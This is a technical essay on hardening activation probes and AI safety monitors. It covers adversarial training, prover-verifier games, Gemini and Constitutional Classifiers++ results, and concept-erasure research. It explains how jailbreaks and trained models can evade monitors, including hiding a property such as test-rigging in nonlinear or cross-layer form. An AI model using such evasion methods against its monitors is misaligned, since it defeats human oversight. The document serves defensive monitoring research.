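A search may find only a few misses, but a developer can use a language model to write variants of them. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tested this with one to ten real examples. For the five best types of probe, doubling the examples this way raised AUC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the examples by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the language model's writing style.

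### The worst-case objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form. With φ for the classifier's weights, it is

min over φ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of ℓ(φ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, ℓ is the classifier's loss on one example, and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. For images, S usually allows every pixel to change by up to a small amount ε. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate change for each input.

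The inner search starts from a random allowed change and repeats

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(gradient of ℓ with respect to the input), −ε, ε )

Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and the clipping reduces any change larger than ε to ε. This method is called projected gradient descent. The outer update then holds the altered inputs fixed and adjusts φ to lower the loss on them, as in ordinary training.

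For a linear probe that reads activations h, the inner search has an exact answer. If each activation can shift by up to ε, the lowest score that a bad case can get is

w·h + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

In the earlier example with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the test-rigging answer at (2, 1) scored 2. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can lower the score by 1.5, to 0.5, and the probe still flags the answer. With ε = 1, the attacker can lower the score to −1, and the probe misses it. Training on these worst cases favours probes with a wide margin and small weights.

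If the loss is small for every change in S, no change in S can fool the classifier. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, and it requires the inner search to find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues checked the search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were similar, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based searches were unlikely to do much better, though they could not rule out rare, isolated exceptions.

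It is much harder to define S for a monitor of language models. A small change to a pixel doesn't change what a picture shows, but changing one word can make a harmful request harmless, and a complete rewrite can leave it just as harmful. Defining S on the activations avoids this problem, and Howe and colleagues note that searching a network's internal states takes less compute than searching over text. However, such a search may cover activations that no text produces and miss rewrites that move the activations by more than ε.

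### Overfitting and unfamiliar attacks

Early work on images showed that more adversarial training can make a classifier less robust. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) measured robust error, the share of test images a classifier gets wrong under attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, robust error fell to 43.2% partway through training and then rose to 51.4% by the end, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a larger collection, robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

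They called this robust overfitting. The best remedy they found was to stop training early, which matched the gains of nearly all the more elaborate methods published since Mądry and colleagues' paper. Regularisation and data augmentation did no better on their own. A developer hardening a monitor should therefore save a copy after every round and choose between the copies by testing them on attacks left out of training. Linear probes have far fewer weights than image networks and may overfit less. Kramár and colleagues saw little or no overfitting in 1,000 passes over their data, but they trained without an attacker.

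The other weakness is that robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against an attack that searched for text to add at the end of a prompt. This also made them more robust to a weaker search that added text in the same place. When the added text came slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When it came at the start, no model reliably resisted it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey with a testing tool, describes an earlier benchmark of 16 models under nine kinds of attack. Robustness, measured by each model's worst result across the attacks, was below random guessing.

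This weakness persists in more recent work. According to *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), adversarial training still improves robustness mostly against attacks seen in training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 image models under six kinds of attack and found that more training data brought diminishing, logarithmic gains in robustness. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for probes that detect when an AI agent has read instructions planted by an attacker. As the training set grew, the gap between the probes' performance in familiar and unfamiliar settings narrowed.

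Known attacks can get past a monitor without adapting to it. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) tested four kinds of these attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. An activation probe missed 33% to 86% of harmful responses, depending on the attack, and two text-based monitors missed 39% to 90%. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that optimised inputs could defeat several kinds of activation monitor, though evading them also made the model perform worse on a complex task.

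Two broad reviews describe a similar situation for AI safeguards as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that almost all state-of-the-art models use adversarial training, but that progress on worst-case robustness has been slow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that experts and attack algorithms can consistently get past the safeguards on leading systems, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes. The effort an attack requires is therefore a better measure of progress than whether an attack exists.

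### Many rounds against a trained opponent

The best evidence on how that effort changes over several rounds comes from a game between language models. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school maths problems. A smaller model, the verifier, judged whether each solution was correct. The prover's prompt assigned it either a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that did so.

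Each round began by training a new verifier from the same starting weights on the same number of solutions per problem. Only the mix of solutions changed between rounds. The solutions came from the original prover and the provers of all previous rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. The prover then trained against this verifier by reinforcement learning. The two sides trained on separate halves of the problems, and a program checked the final answers, so step 2 of the loop took almost no work.

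Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. The helpful and sneaky provers were one network with two prompts, which might have slowed the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate sneaky provers, with three different reward formulas, against the verifiers from five rounds. These provers also generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. When verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on those from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of its compute remained exploitable until round 4.

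The trend depended on the set-up. A verifier with one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. For one size of verifier, they also chose the mix of old and new solutions by checking whether robustness rose from round to round. So the results show that a loop can make steady progress with suitable settings, but not that it usually does.

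The choice of reward also mattered. The most successful formula put convincing the verifier ahead of playing the assigned role, by giving a flat penalty to any solution the verifier scored below average, whichever role the prover had. With a formula that put the role first, the number of steps needed for a successful attack fell between rounds 1 and 3 before rising later. Kirchner and colleagues attribute this to the two roles quickly settling into different writing styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning anything about correctness. A probe trained on too many variants from one language model can fail in the same way.

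The remaining mistakes also became harder to see. Sneaky solutions from early rounds contained several obvious errors, while later ones were mostly sound, with a subtle flaw. In a pilot study with design flaws, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution did worse on the later ones. If people have to label the cases, step 2 may become less reliable as the monitor improves.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a successor to this work, separated solving a problem from explaining the solution. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems, froze it, and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. A sneaky version of the translator argued for incorrect answers. The honest translator's accuracy was 56.9%, nearly matching the solver's 57.0%, whereas a prover trained with a method like the older one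 reached only 22.3%. The sneaky translator needed more steps in round 2 than in round 1, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

Both studies used verifiers that read text. Some of their methods apply to activation probes unchanged:

- retraining from scratch each round
- keeping old cases
- giving the two sides separate data
- measuring the attacker's effort

The result about verifier size is harder to apply to probes. A probe is far smaller than the smallest verifier that failed, but it starts from activations that the large model has already computed. The prover also resembles only one of a probe's two opponents, the search over inputs, because it can change its text but not how the verifier processes that text.

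### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues designed their probes for a different problem, that users' prompts differ from those in the training data. The probes read activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They were trained on short prompts and conversations with several turns. The test sets also included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and prompts from automated red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures. The ordinary prompts differed too, because those used for training and testing came from different Google products.

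Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error on separate validation data. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity. They used the same weights to rank the monitors, so a monitor can have a low weighted error and still miss many attacks.

| Monitor | False alarms on short ordinary prompts | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Red-team prompts missed | Weighted error |
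|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Windowed attention probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The attention probe takes a learned weighted average over all the tokens, and it failed on long prompts. Training on long prompts fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive. The windowed probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It handles long prompts almost as well without training on any. Changing the design also helped more than retraining the same design from different random starting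 weights. The best design cut a typical run's weighted error from 0.064 to 0.025, while picking the best of 100 runs usually cut it by about 0.003.

Keeping the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many places where a probe could score high. A linear probe that kept the highest value of a running average missed only 14% of the red-team prompts, but it raised false alarms on 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

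One system pairs a probe with a prompted language model. It passes prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends only the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either monitor alone. Another pairing beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars are wide.

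In one of two automated searches, Google used a system called AlphaEvolve, which had a language model repeatedly modify a probe's code and build on the most successful versions. After trying about 2,500 designs, it closed about half the gap in test error between the original attention probe and the best possible probe. Its best design performed about as well as the windowed probe. Part of its apparent progress came from lucky random starting weights, so the gains on new data were smaller than expected.

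The other search produced the red-team prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each known attack once, and another model confirmed that the response was still harmful. A more complicated method that revised its prompts using feedback did not do significantly better. All these prompts stayed in the test set, so the study measures what the probes miss but not what retraining on those misses would achieve. Because the rewrites were not tailored to each probe, the 42.5% miss rate is not a worst case.

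### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's published work covers more of the loop, because its developers redesigned their monitors in response to what testers found. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues began with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Testers found harmful answers that looked harmless without the question, so the researchers switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the preceding conversation. They then reduced the computation required with a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% to a larger one. In the final version, a linear probe replaced the small classifier.

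The probe reads activations from every layer and averages its scores over 16 tokens at a time. Its training has to deal with labels that apply to a whole exchange, even though a harmful exchange may begin with many harmless tokens. Each position t therefore has a weight in the loss:

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z / τ) over all positions)

Here z_t is the averaged score at position t, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, scores of −2, 0 and 3 get weights of about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. The loss therefore penalises the probe only slightly for treating a harmless opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

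The probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful responses in about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts by testers whose work was not used in training. A fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar result. The probe's errors were less similar to the Haiku classifier's than two language-model classifiers' errors were to each other, so combining the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. In the production system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

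Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system and counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one method got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost compared with the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% |
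| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 28% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

The final system clearly uses less compute, but it is less certain that it has a lower rate of vulnerabilities. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty rules, the questions and the protected models also changed between tests. The one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack in about 1,700 hours of testing got detailed answers to all eight questions.

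The two-stage cascade had passed the same test, since no bounty hunter found a method that worked on all eight questions. But expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and much effort. A failed search therefore shows only that searchers of that skill couldn't find a jailbreak in that time.

### What a finished loop certifies

A developer can reasonably stop hardening the monitor when a new search, with a budget fixed in advance, finds too few misses to justify another round. If that search produces 300 confirmed bad cases and the monitor flags all of them, the developer can be 95% confident that the monitor misses less than 1% of such cases, because a monitor with a 1% miss rate would catch 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. This holds only if nobody used the search to train the monitor, choose its design or set its threshold.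 The cases must also be independent, so 300 rewrites of one idea would count as closer to one case than to 300.

"Such cases" means cases that the same kind of search would produce with the same effort. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, even after adversarial training. At every model size they compared, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double to keep up. This advantage shrank as models grew and may eventually disappear, but a developer still has to report the search effort along with the miss rate. The classifiers that failed when the added text moved to the start of the prompt show that a different kind of search needs its own test.

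The certificate also applies to only one version of the monitored model. In all the probe tests above, the model's weights stayed fixed while people or programs searched for inputs, so the results may not hold once the developer trains the model further.

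## Testing what remains after a network is trained to hide a property

Researchers in fairness and transfer learning spent years training networks to hide a property from a classifier that reads their activations, for example so that a hiring model's activations would not reveal an applicant's gender. Developers of activation monitors face the same contest between network and classifier, but they want the hiding to fail. Several of the fairness and transfer learning researchers tested what a new classifier could still read from the activations after training.

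### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted to train an image classifier on labelled pictures of one sort, such as computer-generated ones, and then use it on unlabelled photographs. Their idea was to make the network's activations look alike for both sorts of picture, so that what the classifier learned on one would carry over to the other. Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns the picture into activations, a label predictor uses these to name the object, and a domain classifier uses them to guess which sort of picture it is. Each training step goes as follows:

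1. Run some pictures of both sorts through the feature extractor and pass the activations to both classifiers.
2. Compute the label predictor's loss L_y on the labelled pictures, and the domain classifier's loss L_d on all of them.
3. Adjust each classifier to lower its own loss.
4. Adjust the feature extractor to lower L_y and raise L_d.

With θ for the feature extractor's weights and μ for the learning rate, the last adjustment is

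θ ← θ − μ( ∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ )

where λ sets how much hiding counts relative to the main task. Ganin and Lempitsky implemented the minus sign in front of λ with a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. On the forward pass, this layer leaves the activations unchanged. On the backward pass, which works out how each weight affected the loss, it multiplies the gradient by −λ. Suppose that raising one activation slightly would raise the domain loss at a rate of 0.3. Ordinary training would lower that activation, which helps the domain classifier. With λ = 1, the layer turns 0.3 into −0.3, so training raises the activation instead.

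Here the feature extractor corresponds to the monitored model, and the domain classifier is a co-trained probe, one that keeps updating while the model trains. Both update in the same step, the rule that spirals outwards in the xy game. The method still did very well on transfer benchmarks, but a classifier can transfer well even if some other classifier could tell the two kinds of picture apart.

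### A near-perfect score that a new classifier overturned

Fairness researchers adopted gradient reversal to hide facts about people. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested how well this worked. They trained a small recurrent network on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. Alongside it, they trained an adversary, connected through a gradient reversal layer, to predict the tweet author's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age. The data were balanced, so guessing gave 50% accuracy.

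After training, they froze the network and trained a new classifier, the "attacker", on its activations. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets. In the run that hid race from a sentiment classifier, the adversary's accuracy dropped to around 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0%, but the attacker reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

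| Main task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, after training with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary finished within about four points of chance in all four cases. Adversarial training removed some of the information, but very little for gender and age.

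Elazar and Goldberg suspected overfitting, in which the network hides the attribute only in the tweets it trained on. To test this, they trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attribute was readable even in tweets the network had trained on. A likelier explanation is that the adversary lagged behind a network that kept changing, while the attacker could train fully on a fixed one. If so, the adversary's score is a poor measure of the information left in the activations.

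Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Larger adversaries and higher values of λ helped in some settings and hurt in others, and no setting removed the attribute completely.

The gap can be much larger. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) used gradient reversal to fine-tune BERT, an early language model, to predict people's professions from short biographies without revealing their gender. The adversaries again ended close to chance, but new classifiers recovered gender with over 99% accuracy, compared with 97% from a BERT trained without an adversary.

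### Removing one direction at a time

A simpler approach leaves the network alone and edits its activations afterwards. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection, which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict the property.
2. Remove from every set of activations h its component along w, by replacing h with h − (w·h / w·w) w. This classifier now gives every text the same score.
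3. Train a new linear classifier on the edited activations. If it beats guessing, start another round.

One round of removing a probe's direction may not be enough, as the two-number model shows. Its probe has weights w = (2, −1), the honest answer is at (0.5, 1) and the test-rigging one is at (2, 1). The first round leaves the honest answer where it was, because its component along w is zero, and moves the test-rigging one to (0.8, 1.6). The old probe now gives both the same score, but a new one with weights (1, 2) scores them 2.5 and 4. A second round removes that direction too, which moves both answers to (0, 0) and erases everything else the two activations encoded.

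The method took many rounds on real data. *Null It Out* applied it to word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words, to remove the difference between male-associated and female-associated words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. For the biographies, the method used 100 to 300 classifiers, depending on how the text was represented. Removing 300 directions from BERT's activations lowered accuracy at predicting professions from 80.9% to 75.2%.

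But one round is enough in the two-number model. The two answers differ only in their first activation, so deleting it moves both to (0, 1) and leaves the second activation unchanged. The iterative method doesn't find this solution because it removes the direction that best classifies the data, and removing a different direction may do more to prevent classification.

R-LACE, the method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looks for the better direction by treating the problem as a game:

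min over w of max over P of the total loss of the classifier w on the edited activations Ph

P is a projection that removes a chosen number of directions. The set of projections is not convex, which makes the game hard to solve, so R-LACE also allows weighted averages of projections. These averages make the game well-behaved, much as mixed strategies gave matching pennies an equilibrium, and alternating gradient steps solved the resulting game in practice.

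| Edit to BERT's activations | Accuracy on gender (chance 53.5%) | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| Iterative projection, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| Iterative projection, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |

Boxo and colleagues found many directions for deception with a similar search. Their count shows how many different linear probes could work on the unedited activations, but a model might defeat all of them by changing its activations along only one direction.

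### When the contest with linear probes is over

The best single direction to remove is the one that joins the average activations of the two classes. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022), removing it with one projection protected word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why by proving that a linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the classes have different mean activations.

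One half of the proof takes a few lines. Let a probe's score be s = w·h + b, let ℓ₁(s) be its loss on a bad text and ℓ₀(s) its loss on a good one, and let p be the share of texts that are bad. The usual losses are convex, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over many scores is at least the loss at the average score. Therefore

average loss ≥ p · ℓ₁(average score of bad texts) + (1 − p) · ℓ₀(average score of good texts)

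Because the score is linear, the average score is w·m₁ + b for the bad texts and w·m₀ + b for the good texts, where m₁ and m₀ are their mean activation vectors. If m₁ and m₀ are equal, both averages are the same number c, and the right-hand side is the loss of a probe that always outputs c. So no choice of w gives a lower loss than the best constant output.

For the other half, we start from the best constant under the usual logarithmic loss, with w = 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is then −p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀). If the means differ, the gradient isn't zero, and moving w a little towards m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss.

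LEACE is also the name of the smallest edit that makes the means equal. For a property with two values, let d = m₁ − m₀, let m be the mean over all texts, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together. The edit is

r(h) = h − d · [ d·Σ⁻¹(h − m) ] / [ d·Σ⁻¹d ]

The fraction is exactly 1 larger at m₁ than at m₀, so the edit subtracts one more d from m₁, which makes the two means equal. Of all edits that equalize the means by multiplying the activations by a matrix and adding a constant, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. It runs about 100 times faster than R-LACE. On BERT's activations for a set of biographies, it reduced linear classifiers to chance at predicting gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

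When a model trains against a linear probe, refitting the probe stops helping once good and bad texts have equal mean activations. Linear probes can still be useful after that, because the theorem has two limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out both. The theorem holds for the data used to compute the means, and new data will usually show a small difference. It also concerns average loss, not detection at a threshold. Suppose one activation is 0 in every good text, 1 in nine out of ten bad texts and −9 in the tenth. Both means are 0, so ordinary training gives this activation no weight. Yet a threshold at 0.5 would catch 90% of the bad texts with no false positives. A developer who searches directly for a high true positive rate could therefore find a linear probe that training on the usual loss would miss.

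He and colleagues also proved that hiding a property on average can make it detectable within each kind of task. Suppose 80% of a model's deceptive texts and 20% of its honest ones are about coding, and some linear score averages 1 on coding texts and 0 on others. With no other differences, deceptive texts would average 0.8 and honest ones 0.2. To equalize these averages while keeping a gap of 1 between coding and other texts in both groups, the model has to make deceptive texts score 0.6 lower than honest ones on the same kind of task. A probe trained only on coding texts could then detect that 0.6 difference.

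They found this pattern in hospital X-rays after using LEACE to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After the edit, a classifier tested on all patients did worse at finding tubes than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, but the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

### A property stored as a product

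A property can also be perfectly readable in another way when good and bad texts have the same mean activations. Suppose two activations x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and a text is bad when the two signs match.

| x₁, x₂ | Text | Linear score 2x₁ − x₂ | Product x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | bad | 1 | 1 |
| −1, −1 | bad | −1 | 1 |
| 1, −1 | good | 3 | −1 |
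| −1, 1 | good | −3 | −1 |

Both classes have mean (0, 0), so a linear probe trained on these texts outputs ½ for everything. Any other choice of weights has an AUC of exactly 0.5, because each class's scores are symmetric around zero. A quadratic probe, which can multiply activations together, computes x₁x₂ and is right every time. (One linear rule does better than its AUC suggests. Flagging a text only when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 catches half the bad texts and no good ones.)

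The same construction also defeats stronger probes. If the property is the product of k signs, no probe that multiplies fewer than k activations at a time can beat a constant guess on average loss. With three signs, the quadratic probe fails too, but a cubic probe classifies every text correctly. The linear rule that flags a single combination of signs catches a smaller share of bad texts as k grows, only one in 512 with ten signs.

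A contest between a model and a linear probe can therefore converge exactly, leaving nothing for a refitted linear probe to gain, while a slightly different probe reads the property without error. A flat training curve and a fresh linear probe at chance would be evidence only about linear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses an equivalent example in which the activation x₁ alone is statistically independent of the property, so no probe can get any information about the property from it, but x₁ and x₂ together determine the property completely. If a model kept x₁ and x₂ in different layers, a monitor that read only one of those layers would fail however much its developer improved it.

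This happens in practice. After the 35 rounds in *Null It Out*, a linear classifier was at chance, but a small neural network still recovered gender from the word vectors with 85.0% accuracy. After R-LACE, two kinds of nonlinear classifier exceeded 90% accuracy.

### Erasure against nonlinear classifiers

A natural fix is to give the eraser the products of activations too. A kernel measures the similarity of two sets of activations, and it equals the dot product of two much longer lists of features computed from them. For a quadratic kernel, for instance, each list includes every product of two activations. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) played the R-LACE game on these longer lists, then trained a network to make the corresponding change to the original word vectors.

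They tried seven kernels or combinations of kernels. Before erasure, classifiers using any of these predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, a classifier that used the same kernel as the eraser averaged between 49% and 75%. But erasure mostly failed against other classifiers, even when the eraser combined kernels. When the eraser used a quadratic or higher polynomial kernel, a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98% accuracy. A network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used.

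*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains why erasing a property linearly from a longer list of features can fail. The erasure protects the property only from classifiers that are linear in those features. A classifier that computes different features from the edited vectors can still recover the property. Protecting it from every classifier requires the edited vectors to be statistically independent of the property.

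Belrose and colleagues doubted in 2023 that anyone could achieve this in general without destroying other information. They noted that, in the worst case, the property could be encrypted in the activations, so that finding it would be as hard as breaking the code. In 2025, Saillenfest and Lemberger still called the problem largely open in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. Their method brings together the whole distributions of the classes, not just their means.

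Akbari and colleagues later trained a series of encoders to minimise a measure of dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only when two quantities are independent. They tested each stage with several nonlinear classifiers and took the highest accuracy. Their method, Obliviator, reduced that accuracy to about chance on gender and race, where the best earlier methods had left it 8 to 14 percentage points higher. It also reduced accuracy on the main task, mostly in the last stages. This loss was smaller when the eraser could use the main task's labels, and smaller for larger language models, whose activations apparently keep the two kinds of information further apart. *MANCE* (2026) reduces the damage from existing erasers by keeping their edits close to activations that occur naturally.

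*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to compress activations into a code and a decoder to rebuild the activations from the code plus the property's true value. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises any dependence between the code and the property. The paper proves that if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is fully independent of the property, no classifier can read the property from the code, and the code keeps everything else in the activations. For the same amount of erasure, the method lost less accuracy on the main task than Obliviator did.

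The proof doesn't show that training reaches that ideal state, and it assumes that the property is independent of all the other information in the activations. When it isn't, an eraser can't both remove the property completely and preserve everything else. Even so, developers of monitors can no longer count on a nonlinear probe to catch whatever a linear one misses, because an optimiser that works directly on activations can hide at least some properties from both. However, these erasers had an advantage that a monitored model lacks, because they edited saved activations and the model that produced them never had to continue computing from the edited versions.

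### When the model needs the property

A sentiment classifier can do its job without any record of the author's race, so hiding race barely affects its performance. But a model that cheats on only some tasks must contain something that determines when it cheats.

Belrose and colleagues measured how much worse language models predict text after losing information they use. They applied LEACE to the input of every layer in several models to remove information about part of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They scored the models in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. For a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20,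 which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency (2.66).

These models couldn't adapt to LEACE's edits to their activations because their weights stayed fixed. A model in training could move the information from a single direction into a product of two signs, and its nonlinear later layers could learn to read the product. Belrose and colleagues left open whether gradient-based training would get around a ban on linear information in this way.

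Training can't remove all information about a property while the model's behaviour still depends on it. Everything a network computes after a given layer depends on the activations at that layer, across all the tokens. If the model's later output differs between cases where it will cheat and cases where it won't, those activations differ too, and the rest of the network can distinguish them. This rules out an equilibrium in which every possible probe is at chance, as long as the model keeps cheating selectively. But a small probe may still fail, because a successful one might have to be nearly as large as the remaining layers and might have to read many tokens at once.

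The argument also applies only to information the model uses, which may differ from the property the developer labeled. To rig a test, a coding model needs to represent that it can rig the test, but not that doing so is dishonest or that its user would object. A probe trained on general examples of dishonesty may rely on those unneeded features, and training could remove them without making the model any worse at cheating.

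## Choosing how the monitor's score enters the model's training

Training against a probe can remove the behaviour the probe was meant to detect, or only the features the probe relies on. The result depends partly on how the developer uses the probe's score in training. The developer can add the score to the training loss and differentiate through the probe, subtract the score from a reward, use it to label one of two answers as better, or use it to remove examples from the training data.

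| Use of the score | When the probe scores a text | What training gets from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss term | at every step, on the current model's activations | the direction in which to move the activations |
| Reward | after the model writes each answer | one number per answer |
| Preference labels | usually once, before training | which of two answers to prefer |
| Filtering | before training, or after each batch of answers | only a smaller set of texts |

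The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* also distinguishes the loss from the reward. It adds another option, editing the activations during training, which doesn't need a score.

### What the two gradients contain

Let π(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to some prompt. Let h(y) be the activations it computes for that answer, and m(h(y)) the probe's score. The average score of the model's answers is

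S(θ) = sum over y of π(y) · m(h(y))

Changing the weights changes both π and h. By the product rule, and because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

∇S = average of [ m(h(y)) · ∇ log π(y) ] + average of [ ∇ m(h(y)) ]

The text term, which contains ∇ log π, describes how the average score changes when the model shifts how often it writes each answer. The activation term, which contains ∇m, describes how the average score changes when the same answers get different scores.

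A loss term uses the activation term. If a linear probe outputs m = σ(w·h + b), adding λm to the loss on a fixed text adds this to the gradient:

λ · m(1 − m) · (∂h/∂θ)ᵀ w

The probe's weights w appear in the formula, so every training step uses exact information about how to lower the score.

Reinforcement learning normally uses only the text term. If R(y) is the reward for the task and λ the strength of the penalty, the policy gradient is

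average of [ (R(y) − λ m(h(y))) · ∇ log π(y) ]

Here the score only changes how strongly training pushes an answer's probability up or down. A different probe that gave the sampled answers the same scores would produce the same update.

In the two-number model from earlier, the probe had w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and the test-rigging answer at (2, 1) scored 2. If training could move the activations directly, a step of 0.2 against w would take them to (1.6, 1.2) and lower the score to 1. Three steps in total would take them to (0.8, 1.6) and lower the score to −1. The text of the answer would stay the same. A policy gradient would instead make the test-rigging answer less likely.

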